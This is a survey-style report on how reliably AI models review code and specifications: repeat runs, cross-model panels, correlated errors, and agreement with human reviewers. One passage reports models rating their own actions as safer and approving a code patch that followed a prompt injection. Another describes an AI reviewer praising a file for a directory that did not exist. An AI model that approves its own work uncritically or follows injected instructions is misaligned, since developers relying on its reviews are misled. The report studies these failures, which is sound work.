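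The stable verdicts are compatible with the unstable lists of faults. Suppose an artefact has ten faults and a reviewer notices each one independently with a probability of one half. If the reviewer fails the artefact whenever it notices at least one fault, it gives the right verdict in 1,023 runs out of 1,024. Each run lists five faults on average, but two runs share only about half of them, and the chance that their lists are identical is 1 in 1,024.

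Verdicts can vary too when the faults are hard to see. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 33 faulty functions across Dong's eight readings, but it caught 17 of them in only one reading each. Verdicts on Mahmud's modules were more stable, probably because the reviewer found most of them clearly right or clearly wrong, whether or not its judgment was correct.

### Is a recurring finding more likely to be real?

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude configurations on ten small JavaScript applications, running each search for vulnerabilities five times. They compared the results with those of Snyk Code, a deterministic scanner that their employer sells. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in just one.

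These counts suggest keeping only the findings that appear in every run. About half of all distinct findings matched the scanner's, compared with 134 of the 156 (86%) that appeared in every run. This filter would lose 24 of the 158 matching findings. It may work less well in practice, because the study used a looser rule for findings that matched the scanner than for those that didn't. A finding matched if it named the same type of vulnerability, but an unmatched finding counted as recurring only if the file and line were also the same. If a model reported the same extra problem at a slightly different line, it would therefore be counted as a new finding.

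Repeating the review also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. One application had a function that looked like a database query but only printed its text and returned an empty list. In all 25 runs, the models reported a risk of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, although there was no database to attack. In another application, the models reported an SQL injection in all 25 runs that the scanner had missed, and this one was probably real. Since both findings appeared in every run, someone had to read the code to tell them apart.

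A reviewer can also miss the same flaws in every run. On the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at its higher effort setting scored an F1 of only 40.0% against the scanner in all five runs. In each run, it missed every case of path traversal, a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder.

### Nine rounds on one specification

In the experiments so far, the work did not change between reviews. In practice, teams usually repair what the first review finds and then review again. Calboreanu followed this process on AEGIS, a production system in which seven AI agents handle a backlog of more than 2,000 software tickets. Eight files with 7,152 lines in total specify what the agents do and how they pass data to each other. Claude models reviewed these files in nine rounds over about five weeks and reported 51 defects, with repairs after each round that found any.

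| Round | Files read together | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |

The reviewer's task changed between rounds, so the decline may not be due only to faults being cleared out. In the first two rounds the reviewer saw one file at a time, so it couldn't compare what one agent writes with what another reads. It found all five mismatches of that kind from round 4 onwards, once it regularly saw several files together. It found 19 of the 21 version errors and outdated references, many of them visible within a single file, in the first three rounds. Showing the reviewer several files together in the first round might have caught some of the later faults sooner, but Calboreanu didn't test this.

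Repairs also changed the files, and some of them led to new objections in the next round. In round 5, Calboreanu removed a setting that turned on a fallback queue. That made an entry in the file's change history wrong, and the reviewer reported the entry in round 6. Dong saw the same thing when GPT-6 Astra reviewed the reports of the CrossAudit studies. In most of the later rounds, it objected to a repair made to satisfy the previous round.

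Chance is harder to rule out. The reviewer reported the mismatch between `priority_score` and `fix_priority` only in round 8. It had also seen all eight files together in rounds 6 and 7, so narrow scope can't explain why it didn't report the mismatch in those rounds. An earlier repair might have introduced the mismatch, or a prompt change might have helped the reviewer find it in round 8, but the reviewer may also have overlooked it twice by chance.

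Calboreanu ran no repeat audits within a round and accepts that the rises in rounds 3 and 5 could be random variation. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), three equivalent single passes over the same 24 planted defects found 14, 15 and 20 of them, which shows how large such variation can be. To separate random variation from the effect of repairs, a team would have to keep the prompt and the set of files the same, audit the files several times before repairing anything, and then repeat the same set of audits after the repairs.

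### When to stop

Calboreanu ended the audit after round 9 because that round found nothing, but recommends that other teams wait for two clean passes in a row. The benefit of the second clean pass depends on how likely the reviewer is to detect a remaining fault. If each pass independently has probability $p$ of detecting a given fault, then $k$ passes in a row will all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$.

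| Chance of noticing the fault on one pass | Missed on one pass | Missed on two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 92%, as in 11 of 12 runs on the 114-line specification | 8% | 0.7% |
| 33%, as in one of the three full AEGIS rounds up to its discovery | 67% | 44% |

The second row is based on a single fault, so the figure is only a rough guide. But if each audit of the full specification had a one in three chance of finding such a mismatch, even two clean passes would be weak evidence that none remained. It would take eight passes to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

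A model that has approved a file may still find problems in it on a later pass. GPT-6 Astra approved one of Dong's reports in the sixth round of review. Dong's team later sent the unchanged file to the same model with a differently worded prompt, and it returned six substantive findings that the earlier rounds had missed. This is a single case, and the new wording may have mattered more than the extra pass.

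A team that waits for a clean pass may also never stop reviewing. Song's reviewer made about five false findings per artefact in a single pass, so it might never return an empty list. If the team acted on every finding, it would keep making unnecessary edits, each of which could introduce a fault. It makes more sense to count new confirmed faults and stop when finding another would take more effort than it's worth. Earlier runs of the same reviewer can give a rough estimate of that effort.

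### Estimating what is left

Two independent runs can also give an estimate of how many faults neither has found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one run finds 12 confirmed faults, another finds 10, and 8 of them are the same. The second run found 8 of the 12 faults known from the first, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the faults, and that came to 10, there must be 15:

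$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of faults that the first and second runs found, and $m$ is the number that both found. Together the runs found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different faults, so by this estimate one remains.

The estimate depends on matching faults correctly across runs. If the team fails to recognise two of the eight shared faults because the runs describe them differently, $m$ falls to 6 and the estimate rises to 20. False findings also distort the estimate, so the calculation should use only confirmed faults.

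A more serious problem is that the method assumes the second run is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first run found it. Two runs of the same model tend to notice the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones. Suppose the artefact also has ten missing requirements that this model never notices. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 15, but there would be 25 faults.

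Song's experiment shows how large this error can be, because the 30 artefacts contained a known total of 150 planted errors. The first pass found about 80, and the two passes together found about 93. Song doesn't report how many the second pass found by itself. If it also found 80, as seems likely for the same reviewer with no information from the first round, both passes found the same 67 or so. The estimated total would then be 80 × 80/67, or about 95 errors, which would leave two or three to find when there were actually about 57.

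Even with several readings, the estimate can still be far too low. A common version of the method for several readings, the first-order jackknife, estimates the total by adding most of the faults that only one reading found to the number found overall. Dong's eight readings found 33 faulty functions, 17 of them in only one reading, so the estimate is 33 + 17 × 7/8, or about 48. There were actually 110. A team can therefore use a high estimate as a reason to keep looking, but a low one from repeated runs of the same model is a poor reason to stop.

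## Do other models catch what the first reviewer missed?

Repeated reviews by one model tend to miss the same faults, so an obvious next step is to ask a different model. Many teams instead have AI agents review their own code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Self-review usually isn't the only check, since 82% said developers still read most or all AI-generated code before it enters the codebase.

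A reviewer can miss a fault for the same reason the author made it. The two may share a session or a model, or lack the same information, and each cause has its own remedy.

| What author and reviewer share | Why both may miss a fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The session that produced the work | The reviewer sees the reasoning behind the mistake and may go along with it | Start a new session |
| The model, or its family | Training left both with the same false belief | Use a model from another developer |
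| The information about what the work should do | Neither knows the rule that the work breaks | Supply the rule, in a specification or a test |

A remedy for one cause does little about the others. Suppose the company that uses `triage.md` has always treated 5 as the most urgent level, but neither file mentions this. A new session or another vendor's model would still accept 1 as the most urgent, because nothing in the files contradicts it.

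### What shared misses cost

Suppose a set of artefacts contains 1,000 faults, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them.

| | Independent misses | Half of the misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the first reviewer misses | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, faults the second also misses | 10 | 50 |
| Share of all faults that both miss | 1% | 5% |

The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

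Of the faults the first reviewer missed, the second also misses 10% in the first case and 50% in the second case. It misses 10% of all faults in both cases, so a team can't tell the cases apart by testing the second reviewer alone and has to compare which faults each reviewer missed. If no model can find the 50 faults that both missed in the second case, adding more model reviewers won't catch them.

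*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two models on the same 30 artefacts as the study of repeated rounds, but with a different scoring program. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the artefacts, reviewed them in new sessions and found 56 of the 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 of the 56 that Claude had found (63%) but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed (31%). The two models had 65 missed errors in common. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common (94 × 86/150).

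Any two reviewers would tend to miss the errors that are hardest to see, so this overlap doesn't prove that the two models share beliefs or habits. Whatever the reason for the overlap, the second model helps least with the errors that the first one missed.

### A new session

Models judge their own recent work more favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated actions presented as their own as safer and more correct than identical actions with a neutral label. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model reads). The bias was strongest when the model had just generated the action.

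It's less clear that a new session reviews an artefact better than the session that wrote it. Song withdrew that claim from *Cross-Context Review* after removing the doubtful run, which cut the new session's lead in F1 from 4.1 points to 1.5. The new session was ahead in the first run (37.2% against 25.7%) and behind in the second (25.0% against 28.6%).

Language also differed between the two conditions. Reviewers in a new session wrote in English, while those in the writing session used Korean, the language of the artefacts and the answer key. The scoring program looked for keywords shared with the answer key, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. But the model may reason better in English, which would have helped those reviews.

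The two studies are compatible because one measured how models rate an action, while the other counted the faults they found when told to look for them. Reviewing in a new session is still a sensible default because it uses so few tokens. Song's reviews used about 5,000 tokens each, while a session that produces an artefact often uses more than 50,000.

### A different model, or just a better one

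In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code. It returned either the original program or a revised one, and hidden tests checked whether the returned program was correct.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong solutions repaired | Right solutions broken |
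|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Only one of the two mixed pairs did better than self-review, which suggests that the difference between the models was not what mattered. Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's solutions the most, but self-review gave most of the same improvement. GPT-5.5's review made Claude's solutions worse. It repaired no more of them than Claude's self-review did and broke four times as many.

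The best mixed pair scored slightly below Claude working alone and cost about twice as much ($0.44 per problem against $0.23). A team with access to both models would have done better to let Claude write the code. But these reviewers rewrote the code, and GPT-5.5 might have done less harm if it had only reported faults for somebody to check. Only ten of Claude's solutions were wrong, so any reviewer had far more chances to break a correct solution than to fix a wrong one.

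Song's experiment is closer to ordinary review because the models only listed faults. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 95% interval for the difference is 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points, so the mixed pair was very probably better.

GPT-5.4 may have done better simply because it was the stronger reviewer. On the 29 artefacts where every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The headline comparison also used Claude's best run. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so variation between runs could matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude in a new session.

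The best evidence that using a different model as reviewer helps in itself comes from the ten technical documents. All six setups with an outside model scored higher (F1 between 30.1% and 42.1%) than all four setups in which Claude reviewed its own work (17.4% to 24.5%). But on code, Claude in a new session scored highest, at 40.7%. The documents were tutorials, which are closer to specifications than code is, but ten documents from a single author model are too few to be conclusive.

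Outside models also raise their own kind of false alarm. Of their 1,995 false findings, 136 claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, probably because the reviewer's training data didn't cover it. Song sorted the findings by keyword and didn't check the result by hand.

Teams often judge a second model by counting the findings that only it made. That count is misleading unless it's compared with a second run of the first model, which would also find new things. *We Fixed the Scorer First* describes a case where two model families did the same task and each found problems that the other missed. Only one could run code, one used about twice as many tokens as the other, and neither repeated the task, so there's no way to know how many of the extra findings came from the change of family.

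### How often models make the same mistake

Shared mistakes are easiest to measure on multiple-choice tests, where it is clear whether two models picked the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured them across hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, according to Song, pairs of models that were both wrong picked the same answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. For two Llama models, one built on the other, the figure was 97%. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so two strong reviewers may be less independent than two weak ones.

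Voting can't remove a mistake that most models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote discarded many of those right answers. Mahmud's vote among vendors did help slightly with hardware modules.

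A panel can also report every finding from any member, which has the same trade-off as combining the lists from repeated runs. Dong's pooled reviewers caught more faulty functions than GPT-5.6 Terra alone but rejected more than twice as many correct ones.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often current models fail the same coding tasks, though the tasks involved writing code, not reviewing it. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from real projects. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 16% of the chains, or about 45. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All ten also completed another 16%, which suggests that much of the overlap arises because some chains are easier than others.

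When models in the same study judged whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right only 53% of the time, far worse than on Mahmud's short modules. Two reviewers this close to guessing wouldn't make a reliable pair even if their mistakes were independent.

### Rules that no reviewer knows

Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments to find out which faults reviewers share. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug in each. Every reviewer read each function five times, without a specification.

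The first set contained textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages, and Claude caught all of them in every run. The second set contained bugs that broke the conventions of a particular field. Claude caught three of these in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It missed the fifth in all five runs. That bug was in a function that estimated interest rates linearly where the bond market uses a logarithmic method. Each time, Claude raised a concern about sorting and then approved the code.

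The third experiment used more trade rules and four reviewers. Amazon Q ran on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two of the four came from the same model family. The table shows how many of the five runs caught each bug.

| Planted bug | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
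| External cause of injury allowed as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check on a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Error in an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A model from a different family can catch the fuel reserve bug. Claude gave the swapped times as the official rule in all five runs, while Gemini caught the swap every time. None of the four models had learned the diagnosis rule, so choosing a different one would not have helped. Related models don't necessarily miss the same bugs, since Amazon Q missed the ship number bug that Claude always caught.

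Zietsman chose these bugs to test the idea that reviewers miss the same bugs, so the results show that such bugs exist but not how common they are. Each experiment also used only five bugs. Zietsman uses the results to argue for specifications that a program can run.

When a reviewer misses a fault because it doesn't know a rule, the remedy is to supply the rule. In an early run of the second experiment, the functions' descriptions stated the trade conventions, and Zietsman had to remove those conventions because Claude was comparing the code with the description. Once the task description contained the missing rule, Dong's reviewer likewise diagnosed nine faults that it had never caught before.

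More background does not help reviewers if it leaves out the rule in question. When Song gave some outside reviewers the original request along with the artefact, their F1 scores were between 3.0 points lower and 0.2 points higher than without it. Even with the request, GPT-5.4 found only 21% of the planted cases of missing functionality, barely more than the 19% Claude found without it.

### Four vendors on one small specification

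Calboreanu reached a more optimistic conclusion about shared blind spots. Models from four vendors reviewed the 114-line specification, which contained five planted defects, including the field name mismatch. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five in each of their three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the mismatch in one run, and Grok 4.3 missed an outdated reference in all three. The two models missed different defects, so the panel as a whole found all five.

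GPT-5.5 and Gemini also found every defect without the panel, so the test was too easy to show what a panel adds. It had five defects in 114 lines, or about 44 per 1,000 lines, while the production audit found about 7 per 1,000. The reviewers also had a checklist of what to compare, and all the information they needed was in the files. This result is compatible with Zietsman's study, where reviewers did well under similar conditions but failed when the decisive rule was outside the files. The panel's result suggests that models can find internal contradictions in a short document, but it is little evidence of whether they can find requirements that the document never mentions.

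Calboreanu also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 between the author's own labels for 18 production defects and the most common label from four models. No second person labeled the defects. The models were given descriptions of defects that an earlier audit had found, so the kappa measures whether they categorize known defects as Calboreanu did, not whether they would find them. With only 18 defects, the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 1.00. Agreement on severity was lower, at 0.46, with an interval that extends almost to zero.

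### Eighty agents and one test

Agreement among many agents can look like strong evidence even when they all rely on the same false assumption. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in which more than 80 agents endorsed a flaw that didn't exist. They included all ten dedicated reviewers, one of which used a more capable model.

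The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, in which a program's responses let an attacker tell whether a tampered message decrypted to a valid format. With enough responses, the attacker can recover the secret. The agents assumed that a valid format meant the program had recovered the real key. That is true for the original message, but a tampered message with a valid format yields a wrong key, which fails a later check. The program responds the same way whether or not the tampered message has a valid format, so the attacker learns nothing from the response.

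A fresh instance exposed the mistake by compiling OpenSSL and running three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values. The test didn't depend on the assumption, which an eighty-first reviewer might have repeated.

Agarwal later added a reviewer from a different model family as a final stage. In work on another library, this reviewer found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that the first family had approved, as well as three bugs that the first family had missed. Over the whole campaign, it eliminated about five false candidates, or roughly 3% of all rejected candidates. The share is small partly because this reviewer came last, after earlier stages had removed the easy ones. Agarwal worked alone, changed the method along the way and never ran it without the outside reviewer, so it's unclear how many of these errors another review by the first family would have caught.

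Agents can also agree to reject a real fault. They unanimously dismissed an overflow in an image library because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack work, found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

### Passing on an earlier verdict

A second model adds little if it mainly repeats what the first one concluded. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested this on a simulated six-step supply chain with an AI agent at each step. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps. Each agent then filed a report, which could name the step where it suspected the fault had entered. A different model acted as auditor and had to identify from the reports where the fault had actually entered.

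In 95% of cases, the auditor chose a step that one of the agents had suggested, so it was almost bound to fail when none of them had suggested the right one. Arslan then deleted only the suggestion from each report and left the observations. The table shows the auditor's accuracy with agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

| | Reports with the suggestion | Reports without it | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
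| No agent suggested the right step | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| An agent suggested the right step | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |

The auditor could often find the right step from the observations, but it followed the agents' conclusion when it was given one. Stronger auditors did the same. When no agent had suggested the right step, GPT-5 was right 5.0% of the time with the agents' suggestions and 28.1% without them. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 13.5% of the time with them and 52.5% without them.

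The auditor also repeated agents' false alarms. In 7,996 cases with no fault and no complaint from any agent, it blamed no step. When an agent had wrongly reported a fault, the auditor blamed a step that was not at fault in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. These results were therefore not independent confirmation of the agents' reports.

Hiding the first verdict doesn't always help, because a correct suggestion is useful. Removing the suggestions raised overall accuracy from 26.0% to 35.5% with the GPT-4.1 mini agents, which were usually wrong, and made almost no difference with the Claude agents, which were usually right. In a second simulation of a software delivery process, removing wrong suggestions helped even more, and removing correct ones did no clear harm.

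Both settings are artificial, and tracing a fault to its source isn't the same as reviewing code. Still, a team can easily avoid the problem by giving the second reviewer the code or specification and any test results first, and showing it the earlier findings only after it has written its own.

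## How far do AI and human reviewers agree?

AI reviewers often reach the same verdict as human reviewers but raise mostly different points. Two human reviewers also raise the same points less often than one might expect, so this difference doesn't by itself show that AI reviewers are worse.

"Agreement" can mean several things. Suppose a person and an AI reviewer both reject `triage.md` and `repair.md`, the two files from the start of this report. They agree on the verdict, but the person may have objected to skipping unranked records, while the AI reported the mismatched field names. If a developer then renames the field, she has accepted the AI's comment, but this doesn't show that the person would have made it. Two reviewers can even flag the same line for different reasons, one because no file writes `fix_priority` and the other because "highest" is ambiguous.

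| Kind of agreement | What researchers compare | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Two decisions to pass or fail | Whether both reviewers noticed the same fault |
| Same faults | Two lists of findings | Whether the findings that only one reviewer made are real |
| Acceptance | The AI's comment and what the developer did next | Whether the comment was right, and what the AI missed |
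| Same reasons | Two explanations | Whether the shared explanation is correct |

### Ninety percent agreement and a kappa near zero

Agreement on verdicts is easier to measure than other kinds of agreement, but also easier to misread. In this invented example, a person and an AI reviewer each judge the same 100 changes.

| | AI passes it | AI fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes it | 90 | 5 | 95 |
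| Person fails it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 changes, yet they never reject the same one. Since each passes 95% of the changes, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Cohen's kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

which is very slightly worse than chance.

In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) asked two models to choose the better version in each of 146 pairs of Java snippets. Each pair contained an original and a refactored version, which reorganised the code without changing what it did. ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with the human reviewers on 91.8% of the pairs and Llama 4 Scout on 82.9%.

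However, the human verdict was the same for all 146 pairs. Developers had checked that each refactoring was correct, and Amorim and colleagues counted that as a preference for the refactored version. A program that always picked the refactored version would have scored 100%, and kappa between either model and the human verdicts is exactly zero. The refactored version also always came second in the prompt, so a model that favored the second option would have agreed with the human verdicts more often. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.73 between the two models, but its table of counts gives about 0.09.

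The "shallow reasoning" in the title is hard to confirm from this study. Four researchers read the models' explanations, but only for the 33 pairs where at least one model disagreed with the human verdict. They attributed 13 of these to missing context, such as a new method that depended on data from outside the snippet. In ten, the model had misread what the code did. For example, ChatGPT wrote that one refactoring "may lose functionality" when the change only gathered repeated checks in one place. Because the researchers didn't study the 113 pairs where both models agreed with the human verdict, the study can't show how often the models were right for a poor reason. Mahmud's audit of hardware reviews did check the reasons behind correct rejections, and found that 94% named the real fault.

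Kappa can mislead too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of scientists judged whether criticisms of a paper came with enough evidence. They gave the same answer 88.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. That doesn't necessarily mean they were guessing, because nearly all the criticisms had enough evidence, which left few cases to test whether they could recognize one that didn't. It's safest to publish the whole table of counts, so that readers can see how often both reviewers objected to the same thing.

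### What people and AI agents comment on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation is about a particular block of changed code. People started 44% of them, and AI review agents such as CodeRabbit and GitHub Copilot started the rest.

More than 95% of the agents' opening comments reported a defect or suggested an improvement to the code. People also suggested many improvements, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" Another 4% to 6% shared knowledge about the project, for example by pointing to a file that already did something similar. On human-written code, 88% of the agents' comments named a weakness and proposed a fix without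 asking anything, compared with 31% of people's comments.

A question like the one about `MockTokenCredential` can expose a fault that neither the reviewer nor the author could have named in advance, since the author may realise while answering that there was no good reason for the change. None of the benchmarks in the earlier sections would credit a reviewer for asking it. But vendors built these agents to report problems, so the results show how the products behave and give little evidence of what a model could ask if a team wanted questions. Another caveat is that GPT-4.1 mini sorted the comments into types, though its labels matched one researcher's well on a sample of 383 (kappa 0.85).

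The AI and human reviewers usually commented on different code, so this study can't show how often they would have raised the same fault. Some of the human reviewers may also have used AI to write their comments.

### Suggestions that developers don't adopt

The study's most quoted result is that developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of those from people. These rates cover only explicit suggestions, in which the reviewer writes replacement code that the author can commit directly. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

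| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Not adopted | about 11,200 | about 73,400 |

The agents therefore made about as many suggestions that developers adopted as people did, and more than six times as many that developers did not adopt. Agents wrote out replacement code in more than half of the conversations they started, while people did so in only a fifth of theirs, perhaps mostly when the fix was obvious.

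Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later commit changed the same line, brought it closer to the suggested code, and stayed in a pull request that the project merged. A correct suggestion therefore counted as unadopted if the developer fixed the problem another way or abandoned the pull request.

To find out why developers did not adopt the agents' suggestions, the researchers read 383 cases where someone had replied. The share for postponed suggestions is the remainder after subtracting the other shares from the total.

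| Reason in the reply | Share | Did the developer accept that there was a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect | 28.7% | No |
| The developer fixed it another way | 24.0% | Yes |
| It was unnecessary or already handled | 16.4% | No |
| The developer claimed to have fixed it, but no matching commit exists | 11.2% | Yes |
| The developer preferred another style or implementation | 10.2% | Unclear |
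| The developer postponed it | about 8.5% | Yes |
| Unclear | 1.0% | Unclear |

In about 44% of these cases, the developer seems to have accepted that the agent had found a real issue. Developers didn't adopt 83% of the agents' suggestions. Even if 28.7% of the unadopted suggestions were incorrect, those incorrect suggestions would make up only about 24% of everything the agents suggested.

That estimate is unreliable because the cases with a reply are unusual. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that agents started ended after the agent's first comment, so most ignored suggestions have no recorded explanation. Developers may have ignored them because they were plainly wrong, or because ignoring a bot doesn't offend anyone. A human reviewer may be a maintainer who can refuse to merge the change, which gives the author a reason to adopt a suggestion regardless of its quality.

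The gap narrows when the measure includes any later change that addressed the comment, whether or not it followed suggested code. On human-written code, 47.6% of the conversations that people started led to such a change, compared with 24.5% of those that agents started, excluding changes made after the other side joined the conversation. But people and agents mostly commented on different code, and the study can't show how much of the difference comes from that, from better comments or from the commenter's standing.

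### Concerns about instruction files

We can only measure whether an AI reviewer raises the same faults as people if both review the same work. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) makes this comparison for agent instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which tell a coding agent which commands to run and which conventions to follow in a project. Much like `triage.md`, these files are specifications written in prose, and no test suite can show that they are right.

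The researchers collected concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files on GitHub. Two people checked each concern against the project, the later discussion and the web, and discarded the few that were false. That left 1,912 concerns in the 446 pull requests that the researchers could reconstruct as they stood at the time of review. OpenCode running DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex running GPT-5.5 then each reviewed every pull request, with access to the full repository but not the web. Two human judges counted a concern as covered only if they could quote a passage from the AI's review that made the same point in the same direction.

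| What the human reviewer was concerned about | Concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command, path or link doesn't work | 134 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| The content is out of date | 69 | 7.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| A file, command or practice never existed | 38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Something is missing | 648 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
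| Spelling, formatting or layout | 76 | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| The rule or file shouldn't exist | 98 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| The content has no value | 146 | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| The content is in the wrong place | 94 | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| The content addresses the wrong reader | 32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All concerns, including types not shown | 1,912 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

Together, the three products covered only 6.9% of the concerns, and in 78% of the pull requests they covered none. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three missed, where the outcome was known, and on 55% of those that at least one covered.

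The counts don't fit neatly with Yang and colleagues' explanation that coverage depends on whether a concern can be checked against facts. The paper reports coverage of 5% to 7% for broken commands, outdated content and factual errors, and at most 2.2% for whether an instruction is warranted. But the 2.2% is the best result for the last four types of concern in the table combined. On whether a rule or file should exist at all, OpenCode and Claude Code each covered 5.1%, about the same as the best result for factual errors. None of the products covered any of the 38 concerns about things that never existed, although a program can easily check whether a file exists. Most rows contain fewer than ten hits per product, so many of the differences between them could be chance.

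The results look more like a general lack of overlap between AI and human reviewers. In ordinary use, 19.0% of AI reviewers' comments on these files were about formatting and structure, compared with 2.8% of human reviewers' comments. But when people raised a formatting concern, the three products almost never raised the same one.

The study's design may also explain part of the low coverage. Each product ran its standard review command, which is built mainly for code. In the wider collection of 2,870 pull requests, 69% also changed other files, so an AI reviewer could easily use its few findings on the code. Codex had the lowest coverage, and 32% of its reviews were shorter than 600 characters. Yang and colleagues attribute its ranking to how much it engaged with the files, not to its capability. They ran each product once and didn't test a prompt that asked specifically about the instruction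 file or included a checklist. The study therefore shows that a team can't rely on standard review commands for these files. It doesn't establish a limit on what the models can find, although Yang and colleagues claim it does.

People don't review instruction files thoroughly either. In 71.9% of the pull requests, no reviewer of any kind made a substantive point about the file.

### What the AI raises and people don't

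A low score on human concerns would matter less if the AI's other findings were good. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of those findings, and they gave an AI reviewer no credit for a valid concern that no person had raised. They give three examples of bad findings. In one, an instruction file mentioned a directory that didn't exist, and OpenCode praised the file for describing the folders correctly.

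Another example is less clear. Claude Code and Codex both told an author that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, although a person had confirmed that it was Java 21. The paper calls this a fabrication, but Java 25 is a real long-term support version, released in September 2025. If the pull request is older than that, the models were wrong about the date but didn't invent the version. Three examples are too few to show how common these mistakes are.

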